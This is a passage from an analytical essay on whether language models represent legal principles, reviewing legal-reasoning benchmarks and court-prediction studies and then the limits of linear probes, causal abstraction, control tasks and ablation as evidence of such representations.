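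The accuracy at each level is more informative about recall. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model in the Supreme Court study, got 57% right with no help. It got only 61% when given the facts, the issue and the name of the law, but 82% when the content of the rule was added. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from not knowing the rule. The increase may exaggerate its ability to apply rules, because an expert who selects the relevant rule has already done much of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an even smaller model, got only 74% right even when the prompt included the conclusion, so some of its errors had little to do with law.

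### Comparing a case with a precedent

Lawyers often argue that an earlier decision should not govern a new case because the two differ in some important way. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) tested language models on this skill in US trade secret law. Each case is a list of standard facts, called factors, each favouring one side. A diagram links the factors to broader concerns, such as whether the owner tried to keep the information secret, and marks each link as strong or weak.

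Suppose a company lost an earlier case partly because it had revealed its process at a public conference. In the new case, it revealed the process while negotiating a sale, not at a public conference. The defendant can downplay this difference because the company was careless with its secret both times. If nothing in the new case suggested carelessness, the company could emphasise the difference. Zhang and colleagues call a difference significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it.

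They tested six models on 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List the differences that weaken the comparison | 100% |
| Judge whether one difference can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed | 64.82–92.09% |
| Find every significant difference | 11.46–33.99% |

All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the fall from 100% to 34% or less. An answer to the last task counts only if it contains exactly the right set of differences. One example pair has four differences to check. If a model judged each one correctly 78.66% of the time, as the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B did, it would get all four right about 38% of the time (0.7866⁴ ≈ 0.38). Qwen scored 33.99%. For GPT-5, which judged single differences correctly 92.09% of the time, the same calculation gives 72%, far above its actual score. Errors on single differences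 therefore roughly account for Qwen's score but not for GPT-5's, which suggests that GPT-5 had difficulty combining the steps.

It is less clear how much this has to do with law. The models read labelled factors and a diagram instead of a story, and had to follow formal definitions, so a mistake could come from losing track of the links in the diagram. In one example, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, called a difference significant because it missed one path. A lawyer who understands why secrecy matters might also do badly at this exercise. But the format makes it hard to succeed by remembering a similar case, so the failures count against the idea that these models can reliably compare cases by their underlying concerns.

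The sixth model, a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning, scored 30.04% on judging single differences, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. It scored zero on finding all the significant differences. The ability to do these tasks therefore depended heavily on the reasoning that the other version wrote before answering.

### Predicting what courts decide

Real judgments seem to offer a more natural test, and human rights cases often depend on weighing one consideration against another. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the Court found a violation and give its reasons. The Court's analysis has four steps. It determines whether there was an interference with expression,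 whether the interference had a legal basis, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In the last step, the judges weigh free expression against considerations such as public safety.

Across 22 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 77% to 82% of the time, depending on the prompt. The Court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have done about as well. The model's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it could identify the cases where the Court allowed a restriction on speech.

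Its written reasoning was better than this might suggest. Even without instructions about the four steps, it nearly always went through them, and three senior law students rated its steps 3.95 out of 5 on average for completeness. The average rose to 4.45 when the prompt spelled out the steps. But the students found more serious shortcomings in the final step, weighing, than in the others.

In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, for example, prison authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction partly because staff could not reasonably check large quantities of such papers for hidden messages, whereas published books pose less of a risk. GPT-5.4's analysis missed this practical point and scored 2 out of 5 for the weighing step. It knew which question to consider but did not recognise a fact that mattered a great deal to the answer. (It was also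 at a disadvantage, because it had not seen the parties' submissions to the Court.)

Raina and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.08 between the quality of the reasoning and the accuracy of the predictions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the ratings were high and the students' agreement on exact scores was barely better than chance. Ratings with so little reliable variation would be unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Each prompt also produced only four or five wrong predictions.

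The study also casts doubt on tests in which language models mark written answers. The three models that Raina and colleagues used as judges agreed with one another more than the students did, but their ratings of completeness correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions have a similar problem with baselines. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices' votes reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. They also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

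Forecasters knew long before language models that judges' votes can be predicted without legal analysis. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, by Ruger and colleagues, compared legal experts with a statistical model that ignored the specific law and facts of each case, and the model did notably well. An even simpler method is to pick the side that brought the appeal, which has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to the newsletter Legalytics.

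Forecasting is therefore a poor test of premise 1. A model can do well by knowing how the justices usually vote, and even perfect legal reasoning could produce poor forecasts because the justices themselves disagree about the law. However, the errors on technical cases suggest that the models relied on the politics of a dispute even when the legal details decided it.

### Published scores for Qwen 2.5 32B

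Little published evidence exists about the model whose probe failed. *JBE-QA* (2025), a dataset of Japanese bar exam questions, includes scores ranging from 0.581 to 0.727 for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 0.695 to 0.750 for the larger Qwen 2.5 72B.

These scores are probably less impressive than they look. They appear to be F1 scores, which combine the share of true statements a model identifies with the share of its "true" answers that are correct. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a later study that used the same dataset, warns that a bias towards answering "true" inflates F1. If half the statements were true, a model that always answered "true" would score 0.67. On that assumption, some of Qwen 2.5 32B's results are no better than this, and its best is only slightly higher.

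Related models have not done well either. Calais and colleagues report 57% for the 14B model, and *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 72B on 21 written papers from the Brazilian bar exam. It averaged 5.21 out of 10, below the pass mark of 6, and passed five papers. A language model did the marking, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 under the same marking.

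None of this proves that Qwen 2.5 32B is incompetent in the relevant sense, because the argument requires competence with only one principle, and bar exams depend heavily on the details of national statutes. A model could do badly on Japanese property law and still apply equal protection well. In the Brazilian study, the models together averaged 87% on legal philosophy without help, compared with 50% on criminal law. Calais and colleagues describe legal philosophy as guided more by broad principles than by detailed rules. But they describe international law the same way, and the models averaged only 62% on it.

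Premise 1 is therefore unproven for the model the argument relies on. The evidence of competence is much better for leading commercial models, which can state the standard legal tests and usually apply clear rules correctly, but the probing study did not examine those models. Even for them, the evidence is weakest on weighing considerations on unfamiliar facts, where principles matter most. Researchers could give Qwen 2.5 32B a few hundred pairs of invented cases like the two versions of the market dispute, with each pair's outcomes depending on one principle, and probe its activations on the same cases.

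## Does a failed probe show that the principle is missing?

Even if Qwen 2.5 32B did well on a few hundred invented pairs of cases, the argument against necessity would still need premise 2, that the model has no abstract, linearly decodable representation of the principle. The evidence for that premise is one probe that failed to beat shuffled labels. A probe can fail even when the model represents the principle, because researchers may have too few examples, read the wrong token or layer, assume the wrong format for the representation, or label the cases by a distinction the model doesn't use.

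### Too few cases

The Supreme Court study fitted each probe on about 39 cases, but Qwen 2.5 32B has roughly 5,000 activations per token at each layer. If the model represented the principle perfectly, how much could a probe find with so few cases and so many activations?

Assume that each case's score is exactly a weighted sum of its activations, $w \cdot x$, with no noise, and that the activations are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. With $n$ training cases and a much larger number $p$ of activations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training scores exactly. A ridge probe with a very small penalty picks the smallest of them, the minimum-norm solution:

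$$\hat{w} = A^T(AA^T)^{-1}Aw = Pw$$

Here $A$ has one row of activations per training case, so $Aw$ is the list of training scores. The matrix $P$ keeps the part of $w$ that lies in the $n$ dimensions the training cases span, and discards the rest. With three activations and one training case, for example, the probe learns only how far $w$ points along that one case. Because the cases lie in random directions, $P$ keeps on average a share $n/p$ of the squared length of $w$. The error on a new case comes from the discarded part, so

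$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|w - Pw\|^2}{\|w\|^2} \approx \frac{n}{p} = \frac{39}{5000} \approx 0.008$$

Even this is optimistic, because the probe also has to estimate the average score from 39 cases. That adds an error of about 1/39 of the variance, or 2.6%, which is more than the 0.8% the probe explains. So a perfect linear representation would typically give a held-out R² slightly below zero.

A permutation test hardly helps. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between predicted and true scores on new cases is about $\sqrt{n/p}$, or 0.09, while chance produces correlations of about ±0.14 across 49 cases. By a rough calculation, the probe for a single principle would beat 99% of its shuffled versions only about 4% of the time.

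Yet the other tuned models passed, so their activations can't fit these assumptions. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a probe finds high-variance directions more easily. If the principle lies along a direction with $s$ times the variance of every other direction, a similar calculation gives

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{p(p+n)}{(p+sn)^2}$$

With 39 cases and 5,000 activations, R² is about 0.13 when $s$ is 10 and 0.68 when $s$ is 100. A test of this size therefore finds a principle only if it accounts for an unusually large share of the variation among activations. But a low-variance direction can still matter, because later layers can amplify small differences. The 49 Supreme Court cases probably vary most in the kind of dispute, so the test is better suited to finding topics than principles that apply across topics.

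A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how much training data it has. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) trained a probe to identify which of 12 labels came first on the route that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had chosen through a maze-like puzzle. With the same model throughout, the probe's accuracy rose from 39% to 62% and then to 75% as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 421 to 852.

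A failed test for Qwen also doesn't show that Qwen differs from the models that passed. Suppose the held-out correlation were 0.36 in one model and 0.20 in another. With 49 cases, the first would be higher than about 99% of the correlations from shuffled probes and the second higher than about 92%, so only the first would pass a 99% threshold. But the two correlations differ by 0.16, which is less than the standard error of such a difference, about 0.2 if the errors are independent. To show a difference, researchers would have to compare the two models' prediction errors case by case.

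### The wrong token or layer

A model that names a principle must make its name linearly decodable at some point, because of how the output layer works. The model stores a vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it multiplies each of these vectors by the final activations $h$ and ranks the results. It prefers "equal" to "due" when

$$(u_{\text{equal}} - u_{\text{due}}) \cdot h > 0$$

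The left-hand side is a weighted sum of activations, so it is a linear probe whose weights the model learned in training. (Most models rescale $h$ first, but dividing by a positive number doesn't change which token scores highest.) A linear probe can therefore detect that a model is about to write "equal protection" just before it does.

So a model that names the principle in its answer can't be a counterexample to version (b) of the necessity claim, which says the principle must be linearly decodable. This holds even if a probe fails at the last token of the prompt, because the model may not write "equal" until hundreds of tokens later.

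This supports the necessity claim only trivially, though. The readout shows only which word comes next, and a model that copied "equal protection" from the list in its prompt would produce the same readout. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", the output layer guarantees that the verdict is linearly decodable, but it doesn't guarantee that the principles behind the verdict are. Sion found roughly this pattern in Gemma. Just before the answer, linear probes recovered the model's coming choice with 97 to 100% accuracy, while other facts about the puzzle were much harder to find.

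The necessity claim is therefore worth testing only for a representation that the model has before it names the principle. A better experiment would probe every token of the written opinion until the principle is first mentioned, using cases where the facts rather than the prompt determine which principle applies.

The choice of layer to probe matters for a similar reason. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, which roughly form a circle in calendar order. When they moved the activations smoothly around the circle at layer 28 of 32, the model's output also changed smoothly. At layer 2, the output changed in steps, staying much the same near each day and shifting quickly between days. Gupta and colleagues say the output changes smoothly at layer 28 because late activations map fairly directly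 onto the scores for the next word. A probe on late layers may therefore detect the words a model is about to write and miss a concept that earlier layers used to choose them.

### The wrong format

A linear probe also misses information that the model stores in a non-linear way. For example, a small text classifier could store two features on a single axis, with the sign of the activation indicating whether a sentence mentions food and its magnitude indicating whether the sentence mentions a country.

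| Sentence | Activation | Food? | Country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | +3 | yes | no |
| They ate pizza in Italy. | +1 | yes | yes |
| The train crossed Peru. | −1 | no | yes |
| The lamp broke. | −3 | no | no |

A linear probe detects food perfectly. For countries, its best weight is zero, and any other weight gives an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance. But squaring the activation first gives 9, 1, 1 and 9, which makes countries easy to pick out.

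The network can do something similar. One unit can respond to positive values and another to negative ones, and their sum is the magnitude. Countries are then linearly decodable in the next layer. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a guide to the method, treats linear decodability as a necessary condition for a model to use information later. That can't be right for any single layer, because this classifier uses the magnitude even though the magnitude isn't linearly decodable where it is stored. The guide does say that low accuracy at every layer may mean the information needs a non-linear readout.

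The best-known example of such a format in real language models is the circle for the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with a similar circle for months. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

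If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, how well linear probes can recover the day depends on what they predict. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so seven yes-or-no probes would identify the day perfectly. But a single probe that predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, could reach an R² of at most about 0.66, because days 1 and 7 are neighbours on the circle. The Supreme Court study used probes of this second kind, which predict a degree rather than a yes-or-no answer.

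Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, with Monday evening a little closer to Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When the prompt asked for an hour, moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore appears to have its own linear direction, rather than depending on the circle as it had seemed to.

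The same experiments revealed something like the country feature. When a sentence expressed less certainty about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to it. The centre lies in one direction from Monday and in nearly the opposite direction from Thursday, so no single weighted sum within the plane of the circle measures certainty. A linear probe might still detect certainty elsewhere in the activations.

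The most clearly non-linear format comes from much smaller networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction indicated the symbol, and its order of magnitude indicated the symbol's position. Suppose the first position has scale 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. A sequence with the letter A in first and third place then has the value 1.01 along A's direction. A decoder has to read the last digit to find out whether A came third, and no weighted sum can do that.

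Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that uses a non-linear representation of this kind to produce its answers. That may be partly because most researchers look with linear methods. Still, the small number of cases is a more likely explanation for Qwen's failed probe than such a representation.

### Decoders that find too much

A more flexible decoder can detect a principle stored in a non-linear format, but if it is too flexible, it can perform the computation it is meant to detect. Activations usually preserve nearly all the information in the input, so a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct the facts of a case from them and apply equal protection to those facts, whether or not the model had done so. It could decode a principle that no court has ever used just as successfully.

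*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the activations and watching the model's output doesn't solve this problem. The paper examines causal abstraction, the idea that a network carries out an algorithm if researchers can match the network's states to the algorithm's steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching step.

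One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm works out the order of the names and then uses it to pick the right one, here Juana. To test whether a model does this, researchers run it on two sentences with different name orders. They transform the activations at one layer with an invertible map, swap the part that is supposed to hold the name order between the two runs, and transform the result back. The model counts as matching the algorithm if it then gives the answer that fits the swapped order.

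Researchers usually require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit on the map, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to any output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order. The first assumption holds for text, and the others seem close to true in practice.

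Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. With a flexible map, even language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. An untrained network has no algorithm for completing such sentences, so the map must have supplied it. Results with linear maps followed the models' actual ability more closely. The researchers say this inclines them to think the representations are linear, but they can't justify the inference formally.

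Geiger and colleagues reply that the result is correct but less damaging than it looks. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the maps do give researchers control over its output. But most of the maps lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs.

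Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures of faces show the same relation, for instance whether the two faces in each pair match. If the child succeeds by comparing the relations, the same method should still work when arrows replace the faces. A map tailored to faces would give no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues' own results fit the reply, since their flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training.

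This is a good reply, and it gives a way to test for legal principles without assuming that the model represents them linearly. A decoder of any form can count as evidence if it works on kinds of dispute that weren't used to fit it. But transfer alone isn't enough, because a powerful decoder with enough varied examples could learn the law of equal protection itself and apply it to new disputes. Researchers therefore also need to fit the same decoder to an untrained network, or directly to the text of the cases. If it does as well there, its success is no evidence that the trained model represents the principle.

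### The wrong labels

A representation can also look non-linear, or absent, because the researchers' labels don't match the model's categories. Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on games of Othello and concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by changing the labels. The original probes classified the piece on each square as black or white, but the model represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

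The two labellings are related by multiplication. Suppose a square counts as +1 if the player about to move holds it and −1 if the opponent does, and the turn counts as +1 if it is black's and −1 if it is white's. The product of the two numbers is then +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two numbers predicts the colour better than chance. A linear probe for colour could therefore fail completely on a model that linearly represents which player, the one about to move or the opponent, holds each square.

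The scores in the Supreme Court study could have a milder version of this problem. A principle gets a low score if it was relevant but the argument from it failed, as in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. A model might represent the principle's relevance and the argument's success separately. If each is true in half the cases, independently of the other, and the score is high only when both are true, the best linear probe reaches an R² of 0.67 even with unlimited data.

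The five headings are also only one way to divide up constitutional law. *Roe v. Wade* based the right to privacy on the due process clause, but the study scored privacy or liberty separately from due process. If a model used a single direction for both, a probe would have little basis for telling them apart. Finer categories would be less of a problem, because a probe can add up one direction for racial segregation and another for unequal voting districts. But the probe would need examples of each, and 39 cases don't contain many.

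A critic could reply that a model with different categories doesn't represent equal protection, so premise 2 is still true of it. But if those categories led to the right answers across changes of wording, facts and setting, the model would have an abstract representation that lawyers had not named, and it would be odd to call it a case of competence without abstract representation. Showing that the model lacks the annotator's version of the principle is therefore not enough to use premise 2 against the necessity claim.

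### A competent model and a failed probe

Sion's experiments with Gemma 4 31B show how these problems can arise one after another. In each puzzle, actions A and B led through separate branches of named states to different rewards, and the model answered with one letter. It chose correctly in all 60 of the simplest puzzles and in 48 of 60 with longer branches. Sion wanted to know whether the activations just before the answer also contained information about the branch the model did not choose.

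The first probe had to identify the second state on that branch from six candidates. Sion counted a success only if the probe was right about both puzzles in a pair that differed in the rejected branch, which random guessing would achieve about 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 new pairs. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

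At that point, the evidence was a competent model and a failed probe, much as in the argument from the Supreme Court study. But the probe had a basic fault: it compared the activations with a fixed vector for each candidate's label, taken out of context, and the labels were arbitrary names. Further tests on development data showed that it couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. When Sion replaced the fixed vectors with the model's activations where each label appeared in the prompt, accuracy on individual puzzles rose to as much as 0.82.

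The improved score was also hard to interpret. Each puzzle had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so a decoder could find the chosen state and pick the other. A control that did this reached a paired accuracy of 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe. The improved score could therefore have come from a representation of the chosen state alone. The first result doesn't settle whether the model represented the other state, because the probe could have missed it.

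Sion then redesigned the puzzles so that the rejected branch split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. These paths were swapped between the two puzzles in a pair, but the model's choice and its activations at the two labels were the same in both. A decoder that relied only on the choice and those activations would therefore be right exactly half the time. Before interpreting the result, Sion also checked that the probe could find what it should. It identified the first state on the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.886 and that branch's continuation with 0.756.

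For the rejected branch, accuracy was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), not clearly better than chance. Accuracy was 0.703 when the rules that differed came earlier in the prompt, so that the activations at the labels could reflect them. The information was easier to find in some puzzles than in others, even with the same model and kind of probe.

Sion's rule is to draw conclusions from a failed detection only about the instrument and the cases tested, and not to conclude that the model lacks the representation. Still, the repaired probe had passed its checks, so the result is decent evidence against a signal for the rejected branch as strong as the one for the chosen branch, at least at that token and in that format. It is much weaker evidence against a small signal. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families of puzzles would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage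 of 0.02, and decided not to run it.

The Supreme Court probe has passed one such check by finding a signal in other tuned models. But the variance in Qwen 2.5 32B's activations may be distributed differently, so that model needs a separate check. Researchers could choose a property that the model's written opinions show it has understood, such as which side is challenging the law, and probe for it at the same token with the same number of cases. If the probe missed that property too, its failure on equal protection would be almost no evidence about whether the model represents the principle.

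## Does a successful probe show that the model uses the principle?

The Supreme Court study concludes that most of the tuned models represent constitutional principles relatively deeply, with the exception of Qwen 2.5 32B, where the probe failed. But if the successful probes detected only the topic of a dispute, the other models may represent the principles no more deeply than Qwen does.

A probe can succeed even if the model does not represent the principle abstractly or use it. The signal that the probe reads may track wording or topic, or the model may never use that signal when it answers. A good score on held-out cases therefore supports version (b) of the necessity claim, linear decodability, but does not test (c), transfer, or (d), use.

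### Trade-secret factors in three small models

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, obtained almost perfect probing scores with legal content. They used 26 factors, like those in the test of comparing precedents, that legal experts catalogued for US trade secret disputes. One factor favouring the defendant is that the plaintiff did nothing to keep its information secure.

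A language model wrote short passages that each expressed a factor, in varied industries and styles. A second model labelled the passages and a third settled disagreements. A human check of 220 passages confirmed 217 of the labels. Zhang and Ashley ran the passages through three small base models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, and averaged each passage's activations over its tokens. They then fitted a yes-or-no linear probe for each factor at three layers, using 3,932 passages for fitting and 3,961 for testing. At the best layer, the probes for every factor in every model had a test AUC between 0.998 and 1.000.

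They also used a sparse autoencoder to look for single features that could do the same job. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. In every model, every factor had a single feature with an AUC of at least 0.86, and the best reached 1.00. At the middle layer, five features chosen for each factor averaged about 0.99, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones.

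But a classifier that used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, without a language model, was also nearly perfect. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their probing result doesn't separate a factor from the wording that expresses it. Three of their four sample passages for the missing-security factor describe a shared drive "with no access controls", though the industry and product vary.

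The single features give another reason for doubt. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was best at detecting two different factors, that someone could learn the information by reverse engineering (AUC 0.958) and that the defendant actually did so (AUC 0.951). A feature that responds to any mention of reverse engineering could score this well, because nearly all the passages it has to rule out are about something else. The full probes must have distinguished the two factors to score above 0.99, but they may have relied on differences in wording between passages about what could happen and passages about what did happen.

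Probes can beat text classifiers in a test designed to distinguish them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text classifiers. The activations therefore contained information that those classifiers could not extract from the text. Zhang and Ashley propose a similar test for law, using passages that change the legal facts rather than the wording, such as one in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

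### Why base models passed this test

Base models mostly failed in the Supreme Court study but succeeded here, and the design of the two studies could explain the difference.

Zhang and Ashley's probes had an easier task because they only had to detect whether a few sentences stated a particular pattern of facts, while the Supreme Court probes had to predict how strongly a principle had driven a decision. Like a principle, a factor favours one side without dictating the result, but Zhang and Ashley's probes tested only whether the factor was present. A model can represent that a company left its files open to everyone without representing how much that should count against the company.

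The sample was also about a hundred times larger. Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 activations per token at each layer and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so in both models the training passages outnumbered the activations. Under the earlier noiseless assumptions, the 39-case probe learned almost nothing about the correct weights, but a probe with more independent cases than activations recovers them exactly.

Finally, averaging over the tokens lets a probe detect information anywhere in the passage, including information that a base model has not carried to the last token, which the Supreme Court study probed.

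Researchers could easily find out which difference matters by refitting Zhang and Ashley's probes on 39 passages, or on the last token only, and checking whether the base models then fail. Until someone does this, there is no reason to think that the two studies conflict.

### When the label and the dataset coincide

Surface cues can explain a probe's perfect score even when the label it predicts sounds abstract. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction, which is choosing the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type with 100% accuracy, but each type's 250 questions came from a different dataset.

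The researchers then predicted each question's activations from its dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong, because each type of reasoning has its own dataset. Suppose one activation is 7 and 5 for two deduction questions, and 3 and 1 for two induction questions. A threshold of 4 separates the types. Predicting the activation from the dataset gives the average for each type, 6 and 2. Subtracting these averages leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, so no threshold separates the types. With thousands of activations, the subtraction likewise gives every type the same average in every direction, so the best-fitting linear probe has weights of zero.

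Removing the dataset therefore removes the label almost by construction. If the three datasets had been in French, German and Spanish, the same procedure would have reduced a language probe to chance, but nobody would conclude that the model can't tell French from German. Sahoo and colleagues concede that they may have removed real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. One of their own checks suggests that much of the separation would survive this. When they used only the two datasets with four options per question, the probe was still nearly perfect. (Differences in vocabulary and subject matter could explain that too.)

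They also tried steering, by adding the difference between the average activations for two types of reasoning. On at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong, this corrected 40%, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so

$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

The chosen direction was therefore not reliably better than a random one. But the difference was little more than one question, and with 20 random directions $p$ can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however well the chosen direction works. Sahoo and colleagues showed that the perfect score was confounded, so it can't be used as evidence that the model represents the three types separately, though the model may still do so.

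### Control tasks

An older worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. If it can recognise the word "dog" from the activations, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and fitted the same kind of probe to predict the random tags, which it could supposedly do only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity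 of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is therefore very weak evidence about ELMo.

A high score on random labels does not prove that the probe alone learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test suggested the opposite. The trained model's representations may make random tags easier to learn, in which case selectivity understates how good the probe is.

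A control task would not reveal the problem in Zhang and Ashley's experiment either. A probe could have high selectivity while tracking only wording, such as "no access controls", because it would not be memorising random labels. A better control shuffles the labels but preserves the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predicted which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, with an AUC that was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

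The same idea would improve the permutation test in the Supreme Court study. If the author shuffled the equal-protection scores only among cases about the same kind of dispute, a probe that detected only the kind of dispute would no longer beat the shuffled versions. This would require many more than 49 cases.

### Combinations that the model has no reason to compute

A property can be linearly decodable even when the model has no apparent use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) gives evidence of this using XORs. The XOR of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true. The colour of an Othello piece is an XOR of the turn and the piece's owner, which is why a weighted sum of those two couldn't predict it. A linear probe can find an XOR only if the activations vary with it along some further direction.

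Marks took true and false statements about where cities are, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 decoded, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether a statement had exactly one of two features: Alice as the speaker or the word "not". They did the same for every other combination of this kind (an XOR) that Marks tried. It is hard to see why a model would need this information. But the result did not hold up when he shuffled the model's weights, so it depends on something the model learned.

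The combination may be a by-product of other computations. If the same attention heads carry information about the speaker and the negation, the model may process "not" slightly differently after "Alice" than after "Bob". A probe can pick up a small difference if it is consistent. However, the finding may not apply to every pair of properties. One reader who tried something similar with product reviews and a different model got at most 75%.

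A probe that beats a word-count classifier may be detecting a combination of surface cues that the model produced by accident, rather than anything a lawyer would recognise as a principle. The probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents the principle abstractly or uses it.

By-products can also explain why probes transfer badly. Let $p$ be +1 if equal protection applies and −1 if it doesn't, and let $s$ be +1 for cases about schools and −1 for cases about voting. Suppose that the activations contain $p$ along one direction and the product $ps$, which is equivalent to an XOR, along another direction with $c$ times the strength. In school cases $p$ and $ps$ are identical, so a probe fitted only on those cases spreads its weights over both directions. On voting cases $ps$ has the opposite sign, and the lightly penalised probe predicts

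$$\hat{p} = \frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}\,p$$

If both directions are equally strong ($c = 1$), they cancel and the probe fails completely. If the by-product is half as strong, the probe retains 60% of its signal. Marks found less variation along XOR directions than along those for the basic properties, which would explain why transfer is often partial. The remedy is to fit the probe on many kinds of dispute, so that $p$ and $ps$ do not always vary together during fitting.

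### Removing and changing what the probe reads

To find out whether a model uses a decodable property, researchers can remove it. Elazar and colleagues introduced the best-known version, amnesic probing, in 2021. They fitted a linear probe and deleted its direction from the activations:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}\cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is again the probe's direction, scaled to length one. They repeated this until no linear probe could find the property, and then measured how much worse the model did at its task. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, summarise the result, how well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model needed it.

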